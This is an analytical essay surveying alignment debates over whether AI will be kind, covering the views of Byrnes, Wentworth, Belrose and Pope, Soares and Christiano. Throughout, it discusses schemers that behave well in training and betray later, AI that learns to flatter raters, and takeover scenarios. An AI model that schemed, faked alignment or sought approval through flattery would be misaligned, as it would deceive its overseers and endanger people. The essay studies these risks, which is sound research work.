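Byrnes estimated that about 99 percent of a current model's competence comes from imitation. He illustrated this with guesses about a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1 percent, training on human feedback to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 percent. On these figures, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and all later training by 300.

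The calculation is about where a model's competence comes from, and its motives may not come from the same sources in the same proportions. Pretraining enables a model to imitate both honest and crooked accountants, and a factor of 300 would be more than enough to change which kind it usually imitates.

Byrnes divided a model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that would end in betrayal if a good opportunity arose, and behaviour that is incoherent or bad-tempered. He argued that later training on human feedback removes much of the bad temper but does not favour either kind of kindness, so their ratio stays about as favourable as pretraining left it. In his view, reinforcement learning that rewards success by any available means increases the share of kindness that would end in betrayal. He did not know whether better methods could prevent this entirely.

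He expects later systems to lose the protection of imitation in one of two ways. He thinks language models will more likely reach a limit and developers will replace them with brain-like AGI, which would never have learned kindness from human text. Otherwise, someone will push language models far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks would require so much learning from results that the influence of the text would fade. In both cases the AI would choose whatever actions best achieve its objective. An objective such as "it's good if the human is happy" could lead it to drug people by force.

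After the mathematical advances of 2026, language models seem less likely to hit an early limit than they did when Byrnes wrote. If they keep improving, the more important question will be whether the kindness they learn from human text survives the training that makes them more capable.

### Could imitation be enough?

Some researchers think it can survive, or that imitation will take AI much further than Byrnes expects. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and rebut six arguments to the contrary. Byrnes could accept much of this, but he disagrees with people who think imitation could also produce a superintelligence.

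Byrnes extends his example of the locked-up mathematicians by imagining millions of language models in a virtual world, sealed in a box that is opened after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without an outside teacher. Byrnes thinks that current language models could not do this. To make progress, they would have to keep changing their own parameters and have some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Their errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right, and if they instead kept whatever worked, success would gradually replace human text as the source of their behaviour.

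Cole Wyeth, who argued with Byrnes about this at length, proposed an AI that learns only by imitating people, but over much longer periods, including how they learn. It would discover new things because humans do, and it would keep human motives. Byrnes replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Another network can easily learn to copy AlphaZero's moves at a given stage, but copying the process that makes AlphaZero better is much harder. He thought that anyone who wanted an AI to learn as humans do would have to work out how the brain does it, which would lead back to his own research.

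Other critics accept that future systems will learn from results but expect their good character to last. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought this was more likely than not. Developers could continue to train a model's character while it learned, so that the influence of human values never disappeared. The model could also check whether each new lesson fitted the values it already had, much as people interpret their experiences in light of what they care about. Byrnes's argument that pretraining gets diluted assumes that nothing renews its influence, which would be false under this proposal. But the proposal works only if the character training can distinguish real concern from a convincing act.

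Another commenter doubted that pretending to care would be easier than caring, since people often catch those who pretend. An AI's overseers would have further advantages because they could see all of its behaviour and some of its internal workings. If natural selection under scrutiny from other people produced mostly sincere humans, similar pressure might produce sincere AI systems.

Byrnes answered that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss the plot of a television series and then its actors. He thinks most people find lying tiring for emotional reasons, because they are not sociopaths. He also pointed out that the pressure on early humans shaped their reward functions over many generations, whereas AI developers usually write the reward function themselves and train the AI on it.

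Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether brain-like AGI would break completely from language models. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, he wrote that if developers return to AI systems that plan and learn from rewards, they will probably use language models as components. He expected many of today's safety techniques to transfer. A system built this way might contain a detailed model of human values, but its planning component would still need some reason to act on them.

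The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) had been surprised that the coding agent Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning has so far added only a "thin layer" of goal-directed behaviour to such models. On that view, a friendly coding agent is to be expected and is weak evidence about systems in which the layer is thick.

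He has said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained an AI from a random starting point with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and got one that was not ruthless. He would probably also be confused if reinforcement learning went so far that a model's written reasoning was no longer recognisable in any language, but the model still behaved decently. Developers have little commercial reason to skip pretraining, so the second result would be easier to look for.

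## The case for alignment by default

Byrnes expected the kindness that language models copy from human text to fade as developers trained them to get results. Two arguments that are more hopeful than his share the name "alignment by default". Wentworth made the first in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and based it on a theory about which concepts learning systems form. Belrose, Pope, Barnett and Millidge made the second in 2023 and 2024, after seeing how language models had turned out.

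### Wentworth's argument from natural abstractions

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth began by distinguishing between containing information and having a concept. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees, but no part of it represents a tree. A simulation of every molecule in a village would likewise contain the villagers' values without any part that represents them. In neural networks, by contrast, researchers often find a single neuron, or a simple pattern across a few neurons, that responds to trees.

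Wentworth thought networks learn the concept "tree" because it is a natural abstraction. The exact position of a molecule in a leaf has no noticeable effect on anything far away, because random disturbances in between drown it out. The tree's species matters farther away because it is a clue to what other trees are like. A network with limited capacity predicts better if it keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops the rest, so networks with different designs end up with similar concepts.

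Wentworth argued that neural networks could form a concept of human values even though evolution assembled those values from whatever happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Evolution assembled trees just as haphazardly, he said, and networks still form the concept of a tree. He thought people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70 percent chance that many kinds of system, including neural networks, would form a simple internal representation of human values just by learning to predict.

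One LessWrong commenter wrote that most alien civilisations would think of a sphere, but hardly any would think of the shape of a human body unless they had met a human. An AI that learns from human writing has been exposed to humans, so it needs a concept of human kindness even if that kindness is contingent, as Soares claims.

The AI must also come to want what the concept describes. Wentworth imagined developers training it further on data about what people want, such as ratings. He hoped the raters' mistakes might be too random for the AI to learn. Its existing concept of human values would then be the best available guide to the ratings, and training would lead the AI to base its decisions on that concept. He later warned Turner that an AI can learn raters' mistakes along with their values.

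Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers to pension questions and pick the less helpful answer 100 times. If those mistakes are random, no general rule predicts the ratings better than "raters pick the more helpful answer", which is right 900 times. But suppose the raters choose a flattering answer whenever there is one, and this accounts for 80 of the mistakes. Training would then favour picking the flattering answer if there is one, and otherwise the more helpful one, because that rule is right 980 times.

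The data therefore has to be good enough to indicate human values, without errors so regular that the AI learns the errors instead. Wentworth warned that there might be no data that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 percent chance even if the AI had the right concept, which comes to 7 to 14 percent for the whole path once the chance of it having that concept is included. His overall estimate was about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long run. He mainly feared that people would try one training objective after another and keep the AI that looked best, even though it might only be good at appearing aligned.

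He still considered the path worth studying because an AI that really pursued human values could design its successors without small errors growing from one generation to the next. But nobody would know for sure that alignment had worked.

In a comment on *Niceness is unnatural*, Wentworth said his essay had poorly explained the distinction between human values and the things people value. He endorsed only the claim that the things people value in the world, such as friends and gardens, are natural abstractions, so a learner that models the world will have concepts for them. He was agnostic about whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction. In another discussion, he gave the first claim a probability of at least 85 percent.

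He also thought niceness and cooperation were more likely than "human values" to qualify, though he wasn't very confident. He agreed with Soares that even these might be natural only in an environment made up mostly of human minds. He hoped that experiments would answer these questions before anyone built a superhuman AI.

Wentworth's correction weakens the argument for niceness less than it weakens the argument for human values in general. To be nice in the sense of this dispute, an AI needs a concept of what another agent wants, but not a full inventory of what humans care about. A model can hardly predict human writing without that concept. However, most of the difficulty, by Wentworth's own numbers, is in getting the AI from having the concept to being motivated by it, and his correction does not change that.

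### The argument from language models

By 2023, language models gave sensible answers to most ethical questions and usually did what their users meant. Belrose and Pope's essay *AI is easy to control* argued that, as AI systems improve, developers can expect to get an aligned one before they get one capable of destroying civilisation. Pope later restated the reasoning, saying that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions.

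Belrose and Pope also cited developers' control over training. A parent can praise or punish a child but can't adjust the child's neurons, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. Pope called this "white box" optimisation and said it gives people better control even if they have no idea how the network works. Developers also choose everything the network sees during training. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes Belrose and Pope's view that raising children and training pets seem "much harder than training a friendly AI", but questions why success with systems weaker than people should carry over to much stronger ones.

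Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes replied that almost the whole essay would have to be discarded if developers trained future AI differently. Belrose answered that developers would still adjust the AI's circuitry directly, even in the brain-like design Byrnes expected. Byrnes also thought that competition between developers could lead to an AI takeover even if control were technically easy.

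Direct access to an AI's parameters is an advantage because white-box methods give developers fine control over behaviour. But these methods control motives only as far as different motives lead to different scores, and an AI that only seeks good ratings may score as well as a kind one.

Barnett made a narrower argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He recalled an old essay by Yudkowsky in which someone wishes for their mother to be further from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish without regard for whether she survives. The wish leaves out nearly everything the person cares about. Barnett took this and similar MIRI writings to mean that human values would be hard to specify in a form a machine could use, apart from the problem of getting the machine to care about them.

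GPT-4 seemed to have made the first problem much easier. Anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement that Barnett considered nearly as good as an ordinary person's. He thought MIRI should become more optimistic about alignment, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

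Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict people's judgements easily. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of such a machine but are not the main problem in building one.

Barnett accepted a commenter's summary of his position, which was that developers no longer have to get the full complexity of human values into an AI's preferences. They only need to get in a short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone lacks context and thinks slowly, while a language model could be part of the AI and have all the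 same information about the situation.

Barnett's opponents were right that telling an AI to consult a good adviser is useless if the AI does not want to follow the instruction. But the exchange made one part of the problem smaller. Soares himself wrote to Barnett that learning human values is not all that hard if developers can point an AI at people instead of describing what people value. He thought most of the difficulty was pointing an AI at anything at all.

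### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Soares's reply to Belrose and Pope, *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), which he wrote after skimming their essay, relied on the same distinction. He said that an AI would obviously be able to figure out what humans want, that nobody had ever disputed this, and that the hard part was getting it to care.

Pope complained that Soares had misread the essay in two ways. Soares had taken "white box" to mean that researchers could understand a network's workings, and the claim about values to be only about knowledge. Pope was right about both. He and Belrose did claim that training connects values to decisions. But the ease of making that connection does not show that training will make it, because other things may be just as easy to connect to decisions.

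One participant in the debate with Barnett argued that as an AI's model of the world improves, everything in it becomes easier to aim at, including both human values and "whatever the raters will approve of." To predict which one the training will select, researchers have to compare how hard they are to aim at, and a better understanding of human values makes both easier.

Soares gave an example of how an AI could copy a person's thoughts without sharing the motives behind them. Suppose developers train an AI to think like the mathematician John von Neumann, using a detailed record of his thoughts. The AI might copy him so well that it notices, as he would, that it is not human. It might then ask itself what it really wants, and whether that has much in common with what the strange creatures using it want. The same pattern of thought that could bring von Neumann back to human motives might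 lead the AI elsewhere if it lacks those motives.

Soares's example depends on motives being separate from the patterns of thought that training can copy. If training also copies the tendency to give weight to other people's interests, an AI searching for its real motives might find that tendency. The example shows that a good imitation could hide a difference in motives, but not that it will.

Commenters under Soares's post argued about what evidence could show that an AI cares. One pointed out that GPT-4 does tasks as well as describing how to do them. People usually become a little more confident that a stranger cares about them when the stranger helps them, and this commenter thought the same should apply to AI. Another wanted a theoretical argument, like the one that animals usually care for their young because the genes of those that don't are less likely to spread. The first commenter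 was surprised, since training selects for helpfulness at least as directly as evolution selects for parental care. The second replied that such arguments can fail in more ways for AI, because an AI may change the pressures acting on it.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a later reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects more generally that they offer no theory that data could refute. This objection has force if they dismiss all good behaviour as a sign of understanding rather than caring. Helpful behaviour is some evidence of caring, but it is weak evidence when an AI that only wanted approval would behave the same way. Better evidence would come from cases in which an AI helps someone even though it loses approval or reward by doing so.

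The optimistic arguments differ in how much they depend on an AI wanting to act on human values, as well as understanding them. Barnett's claim about specification does not require this motivation, but any conclusion about niceness does. Wentworth's argument depends on training data with suitable errors, which he doubted developers would get. Belrose and Pope's argument depends entirely on this motivation, because their 1 percent risk estimate makes sense only if AIs reliably come to act on human values and continue to do so.

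### Does alignment generalise further than capabilities?

Soares had argued that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. Millidge took the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). A machine-learning paper had prompted him to think about this by suggesting that reward models, which judge a language model's answers, probably generalise better in most cases than the model that writes the answers.

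Millidge's central idea was that judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and many people can tell that a city has a housing shortage but few can end it. Reward models fit this pattern, since they are often just a small addition to a large language model, sometimes a single layer, and developers get them to work without much effort. Millidge inferred that the large model already contains most of what is needed to judge outcomes. People love to discuss their values, so a network learns about them with almost no extra training.

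A judge can also usually stay safe by treating every outcome it is unsure about as bad, whereas an agent that has to get something done cannot avoid uncertainty so easily. Millidge added that people rarely go wrong by mistaking bad situations for good ones; more often, they don't know what they want or can't bring it about. Young children know when things are not going the way they want long before they can do much about it.

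The ease of building reward models is good evidence that networks represent human judgements in an accessible form, as Wentworth had predicted. The comparison with children is less helpful because it shows only that a child can know her own desires, such as wanting juice. Nobody doubts that an AI could do the same, but to be aligned it has to want what other people intended. Caution works only when the judge detects its own uncertainty, and a judge that has learned to favour flattery may be quite confident.

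Millidge accepted that a good judge is not enough, because a powerful AI searching for the highest score may find outcomes that the judge wrongly rates as excellent, especially if the AI is much more sophisticated than the judge. He also didn't fully understand how developers could instil values in an agent that acts partly on habit and partly on plans. His essay therefore makes a strong case that AI systems will continue to understand human values as they improve, but a weaker case that they will act on those values.

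He cited the struggles of AI agents in 2024 as evidence that doing is much harder than judging. Agents have since become far more capable, so the gap has narrowed.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post from the AI company Goodfire, answers this line of thought most directly. It describes a model that has learned to calculate logarithms but has a bad habit of starting the answer with a 2. When the model uses a wrong logarithm in a simulation of a suspension bridge, the simulation fails, and the model looks for the error. It can correct the habit without help from its trainers.

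Suppose raters rewarded a model both for being nice and for making people emotionally dependent on it, and training taught it to want both. The model may notice that it wants people to depend on it, but it won't learn from a failed calculation that this desire is a mistake. It can only judge the desire by its other desires. It might drop the desire for dependence, drop the niceness, or combine the two into something new.

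The example improves on Soares's original argument because it assumes the model understands human values perfectly. But, as with Turner's diamonds, the outcome depends on what else the model wants. If it wants to defer to its trainers, for example, their objections can provide the missing correction. The Goodfire post accepts that a model could want to have the values its trainers intended, but notes that developers would first have to instil that desire.

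The post also challenges Pope's claim about the order of learning. Even if a model acquires humanlike concern early, later training may work against it by rewarding something else. A model with real empathy might spend time wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best use of its effort, and lose out to a version that just solves them.

### Counting possible goals

Many pessimists also argue, more simply, that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are nice, so an AI's goals will probably not be nice unless something selects for niceness. Carlsmith discussed a related argument about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue other aims later. A schemer could have almost any goal, while an AI that behaves well because it shares its trainers' aims needs fairly specific goals, so there seem to be more ways to be a schemer.

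In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope argued that counting arguments would also show that neural networks never learn anything general. They used an experiment in which a network was trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers. The number of possible rules that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those rules give wrong answers to other sums. The network still learned to answer new problems.

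Adding two single digits is a smaller example that is easier to check. There are 100 such sums and 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18. Suppose a network learns 90 of the sums perfectly. A rule that fits those 90 could give any of the 19 answers to each of the other ten, so 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion, rules fit the training data. Only one of them adds correctly every time, and only about 1 in 12,000 gets at least half of the ten new sums right. If all these rules were equally likely, the network would probably get most of the new sums wrong.

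Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to do well on their training data but no better than chance on new images. Some had parameters close to those of an ordinarily trained network that classified 98.5 percent of new images correctly. Ordinary training avoids the networks that fail on new images, even though they exist nearby.

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should treat them all as equally likely. The rule gives different results depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. The chance that a random line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle is a third if one chooses the line's ends at random, a half if one chooses its distance from the centre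 at random, and a quarter if one chooses its midpoint at random.

Critics replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued that a proper count should be over the settings of a network's parameters or over algorithms, and many more settings produce simple rules than complicated ones. Correct addition then gets much more weight than a rule with arbitrary exceptions. In the single-digit example, suppose each wrong answer among the ten new sums divides a rule's weight by some penalty:

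| Penalty for each wrong answer | Probability of correct addition |
|---|---|
| 1 (every rule counts equally) | about 1 in 6 trillion |
| 10 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 84% |

Each row has the same number of rules, so the results differ only because of the weights. Belrose and Pope would say this is no longer a counting argument. Their opponents could agree and still argue that realistic weights put most of the probability on goals people would not want.

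Byrnes defended a version of the counting argument. He argued that a description of an AI that leaves its goal open is simpler than one that specifies helpfulness, and that many different goals fit the open description. Training would not rule these goals out, because a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal is, whereas a network that adds badly fails when tested. However, Byrnes accepted that counting is negligible evidence if other considerations rule out scheming.

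Another commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI played a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end. The AI learned to go right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. When they placed the coin randomly in a small percentage of training rounds, the AI learned to go for the coin, though it could in principle have learned some strange rule that also fitted those rounds.

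This is encouraging for developers who can create cases that separate the goal they want from the one they fear. Moving a coin can do this in a game, but separating kindness from approval-seeking requires cases where the kind answer differs from the popular one, and raters who prefer the kind one. Otherwise the AI may learn to seek approval and generalise that goal very well. Neural networks are good at learning general rules, which makes a random goal less likely, but does not make kindness more likely than other simple goals that fit the same data.

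### Whether Soares's argument needs a count

Soares can show that niceness is contingent without counting outcomes, but his claim that an AI probably won't be nice relies on a counting premise. When he argues that different details would probably produce something unlike human kindness, or that reflection would probably destroy it, he assumes that kind outcomes are a small share of the likely ones. The strength of that assumption depends on which outcomes training favours.

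A comment on the 2026 post gives a good example of how selection can favour an outcome that is rare among the possibilities. Of all possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, and most would produce a blob with a brain. But evolution regularly produces intelligent animals with legs because legs are useful. Training on human text might favour kindness in a similar way. Rewards for helping people might too, but only if caring helps the AI earn them.

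Belrose and Pope's objection applies to Soares's counting argument, but not to his account of empathy or Byrnes's account of social drives, because both accounts are about how minds work. An optimist has to show that human text can substitute for the brain mechanisms an AI lacks, or that a model trained on that text acquires equivalent ones.

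## Christiano's reply: would an AI have even a tiny amount of kindness?

Christiano's argument required much less of AI systems than Belrose and Pope's, which needed them to act reliably on human values. In a 2023 post, Soares argued that an AI would not automatically acquire cosmopolitan values, such as wanting strange beings to flourish in their own way. Christiano accepted this in the comments but objected to a stronger view that he sensed behind the post and that Yudkowsky stated more openly. On this view, an AI would care so little about people that it would kill everyone for a trivial gain.

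In the same comment, Christiano gave an AI takeover a roughly 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, and he thought that letting one happen would probably be a mistake even if it did not. He had offered a similar figure under an earlier post by Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?* But he wanted other researchers to stop predicting death with near certainty, because he thought doing so made them look unreasonable and hardly strengthened their case.

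### How much kindness is enough

Christiano used "kindness" only for caring about weak agents that already exist. In his example, most people care a little whether actual cows get what the cows want, and they kill cows only when it gets them something they value. Someone who only liked the look of cows might be happier with better-looking cow-shaped objects.

He measured kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He was confident that humanity would spend much more than a millionth. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is about $100 million, much less than people already spend protecting animals and their habitats. Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and perhaps nothing. If so, they were predicting that AI would be at least a million times less kind than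 humanity, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

Soares's point about the details of human kindness has less force against a claim this small. An AI might lack any human sense of friendship or fair play and still very slightly prefer that the people around it get what they want.

One commenter objected that people spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs than on the welfare of the animals that supply them, so a small preference for kindness doesn't help a cow if a larger preference opposes it. Christiano had excluded such cases from his argument. He was disputing only the idea that an AI would be indifferent to people and would use them for their atoms. He thought an AI might well have other desires that conflicted with human survival, and he included that possibility in his 50 percent.

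### Why a trace of kindness might be common

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds observed so far, and they are at least slightly kind. A critic might object that people single out kindness because they happen to have it, and that any species could assume its own quirks are universal. Christiano thought this would be a good objection to someone who expected AI to like art, because people ask about art only because they happen to like it. But any species that builds a powerful AI will want to know whether the AI will be kind to it, whatever the species itself is like.

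A single case can be strong evidence for someone with no firm opinion beforehand. Suppose someone thinks every frequency of kindness among intelligent minds, from 0 to 100 percent, is equally likely, and then learns that one randomly chosen mind is kind. The probability they assign to a frequency below 5 percent should fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. Someone who already had good reason to think kindness rare would change their mind much less, so Christiano's case relies on his view that nobody has such a reason. Humans are also not a random sample of the minds that gradient descent produces.

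Christiano also thought that messy minds have more chances to be kind. If an AI's values consist of a trillion separate preferences, and each independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63 percent. Real preferences would be correlated, which lowers this figure. He claimed only that the chance rises as the preferences become less correlated.

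Christiano argued that training would put hardly any pressure on such a small preference, because acting on it means giving up almost nothing. Byrnes's tofu example is a problem for this argument, because fewer than 100 rounds of correction would reduce the child's mistaken pleasure in Ahmed's meal to below a trillionth of its original size. In a real network, random variation in training would probably swamp corrections that small. But the example shows that a preference can require almost no sacrifice and still disappear, if it is a prediction error that the learner keeps correcting.

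Christiano considered several evolutionary explanations of human kindness and thought each had a counterpart in AI. If kindness is a misfiring of love for one's children, an AI's training to do what people like could misfire too. If kindness exists because the genome is too small to specify anything more selfish, neural networks also have imperfections, and nobody has shown that only human imperfections lead to kindness. He added that human kindness can't simply be a failure to tell people apart, because people easily distinguish relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet care a little about all of them.

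Models also face pressures towards kindness that early humans did not. Developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then deploy them where everyone expects them to seem kind. Yudkowsky expected such pressures to produce something that resembled kindness only in training, just as the human taste for sugar led to ice cream. Christiano found this inconsistent, because Yudkowsky also thought that similar, apparently weaker pressures had given humans a kindness that outlasted the conditions in which it evolved.

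### The argument he found compelling

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were fairly unsophisticated. Culture then made people much more capable, too quickly for natural selection to remove kindness that was no longer advantageous. If selection had continued at full strength as they grew cleverer, they might have learned to help others only when it benefited them. Developers, by contrast, keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable, so training might remove any kindness they had.

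Christiano thought this would matter only if kindness put a model at a disadvantage in training. He agreed that a model trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would stop being kind. One commenter said his comment had convinced them that the chance of kind aliens was somewhat higher than 5 percent, but they remained pessimistic about AI because of this same argument.

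Much therefore depends on what developers train AI to do. A model that helps an elderly man with his pension loses nothing by caring about him, and may do the job better. A model trained to win price negotiations could lose reward each time it took the other side's needs into account. It might learn to be ruthless only in negotiations, or to ignore people's needs in general.

In the discussion that followed Raemon's 2024 republication of the exchange, another commenter argued that slivers of caring are also likely to disappear through competition after training, because AI systems will build other AI systems and those that are better at seizing resources will become more common. This seems doubtful if caring takes only a trillionth of an AI's resources. A population of AIs that grew by a trillionth less in each generation would need about 700 billion generations to shrink to half its original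 size relative to its rivals. Competition is a more serious threat if sparing people takes a lot of resources at the start, when a short delay could decide which AI gets ahead.

### Adding up the contingencies

Yudkowsky had listed about ten circumstances that helped make humans kind, such as their need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict each other. As Christiano understood him, needing so many circumstances left aliens with perhaps a 5 percent chance of being kind, and AI with almost none. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If ten different things each made humans a little kinder, then kindness has many sources, and other minds probably have some of their own.

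An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose ten independent factors each add 1 unit of kindness on average, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1 unit. With only one factor, the typical variation between species is as large as the average. With all ten, the average is 10 units, but the standard deviation is only √10, or about 3.2 units, because high and low values partly cancel out. The relative spread is about a third as large, so humans are less likely to be an outlier, as Christiano argued.

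Suppose kindness requires all ten factors, and each has an even chance of being present. The probability of kindness is then ½ to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. Each new item on Yudkowsky's list would halve the chance that another species would be kind.

Since Christiano was asking about traces, there is a third possibility, that any one factor is enough to produce some kindness. The same ten factors then give very different results:

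| Chance that each factor is present | Kindness needs all ten | Any one is enough for a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 billion billion | 10% |

Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate for AI makes sense if the factors work together like the parts of an engine. Christiano thought they were "just a lot of stuff mixing together", and Yudkowsky had given no argument that the human settings were unusually favourable to kindness. Some of the factors clearly aren't essential. For example, Yudkowsky listed religion, but people without a religion are often kind.

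But one of the other factors might be essential. If Byrnes is right that kindness depends on built-in social drives, the remaining factors may only strengthen the kindness those drives produce, so they would not make an AI without the drives kind. A network that lacks a humanlike brain could also lose several factors at once, in which case the last column is too optimistic. And even if the factors do add up, this shows only that humans are probably typical of evolved species. It is weak evidence about AI systems without Christiano's further claim that their training has its own sources of kindness.

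### Kindness that people would hate

Soares called what Christiano was describing "pseudokindness" because he thought the word "kindness" carried too many associations. He agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But he thought there were many ways to satisfy someone's preferences, and that most of them would turn out badly.

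An AI might simply grant wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up. Soares thought the right approach was something like Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. A superintelligence could work that out, but it might care instead about what people say they want or what they usually choose. Soares suspected that most versions of pseudokindness, if a powerful AI pursued them to the limit, would not keep existing people around.

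He also doubted that humans were pseudokind, which would remove Christiano's only observed case. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could spend the same $5 helping the fish develop into beings that understood friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it about friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. An agent might not spend even a millionth of its resources on something if it sees a slightly different use that it likes better.

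Christiano replied that most people who tried to help some creatures, and found that the creatures hated the help, would try something else. He thought only some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, might press on. He argued that a helper can treat others decently without calculating what they would want after ideal reflection, and that people already respect each other's preferences through ordinary ideas such as autonomy. He asked readers to imagine the weaker species discussing the humans' arrival. One of them hopes the humans will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe, and another is sure the humans will transform them in a way as bad as murder. Christiano thought the first was more likely to be right.

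Soares worried less about creatures who objected than about those who agreed to each step and ended up with an outcome they would never have chosen. He pointed out that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. Another commenter answered that a helper afraid of doing such damage could just leave the creatures alone.

Asking people first protects them well against an AI that would kill them, since they would refuse at once, but poorly against gradual changes that they accept one at a time. Christiano therefore has the stronger argument about whether a slightly kind AI would kill everyone, and Soares has a serious point about whether the survivors would have a good future.

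Christiano's answer also assumes that the AI's kindness would include listening to objections. A commenter in the 2024 discussion argued that humans learned to listen gradually, as people who received bad care complained and had enough power to make others change. On this account, a medieval person with godlike abilities would probably make his loved ones miserable. People would have no such power over a superintelligence, so they would have to teach an AI to listen while they could still correct it.

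### Whether kindness survives more thought

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a related objection. He thought it conceivable but unlikely that an AI of roughly human ability would care about existing beings. He expected the AI to lose this concern as it became more powerful and revised its concepts. It might then care about all the minds that could exist, with no special concern for those already alive, or prefer some idealised version of a human to the actual ones. He thought it more likely than not that he himself would stop treating a being's existence as a reason for special consideration.

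Christiano took this to mean that humans, after enough thought, would replace existing creatures with something better. He did not believe they would give up 99 percent of their kindness towards those creatures. Habryka thought this missed his point and compared the change to losing one's belief in gods. A modern person ignores the spirits once thought to make plants grow because they no longer believe there is anything there to care about, not because they are harsher than their ancestors. He expected concepts such as "agent" and "preference" to be abandoned in a similar way.

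The comparison works only if the AI would discover that people and their preferences were in some sense unreal. People stopped caring about plant spirits because there were none. A superintelligence would presumably understand people better than anyone does now and would still find that they existed and tried to stay alive. It might categorize the world differently, but that alone would not be a reason to stop caring.

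Another commenter replied that an AI with any kindness would steer its own reflection towards something recognisably kind, much as Turner had argued about diamonds. Habryka answered that the process could horrify him without horrifying the AI. He gave the example of people who conclude that only pleasure matters, through reasoning that completely satisfies them but appals him. This argument was stronger, because people who begin with similar values do reach very different conclusions, although most of them still don't want to kill everyone who disagrees.

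### How far Soares moved

In Soares's summary, Christiano argued that humans, the only minds anyone has seen, care at least a little about other creatures in some intuitively reasonable way, so perhaps one should start with a 50 percent chance that the next kind of mind will too. Arguments about contingency might lower this to 10 percent, but they should not lower it to 0.1 percent, especially for very weak preferences.

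He then wrote that the conversation was moving him "somewhat" towards thinking that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, because preferences about existing agents might just be a common way for an AI's drives to turn out. He thought this argument plausibly supported a probability of "at least 1 in 1000" for that outcome, but he was not sure where he would end up.

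Soares's concession was real but narrow. The figure appears to be a probability rather than the share of resources an AI would spend, since he had just been discussing 0.1 percent. It applied to people surviving in a form the AI had chosen. He remained much more sceptical that an AI would treat people well in the way they would want, and he thought Christiano was treating the human way of caring as simpler and more natural than it is.

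He was also "somewhat persuaded" that saying everyone would die could be misleading without mentioning that an AI might store people's brain states and run them later, and he considered adding footnotes about this. He had not tried to quantify his confidence in his overall argument and was unsure whether he would put it above 90 percent.

### What niceness consists in

Soares and Christiano disagreed partly because neither had a full account of what it means to care about someone else's preferences. Carlsmith tried to supply one in January 2024, setting aside whether AI systems would be nice. In his view, a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens do not want to die, a nice agent has a reason not to kill them, even if they value things it finds pointless.

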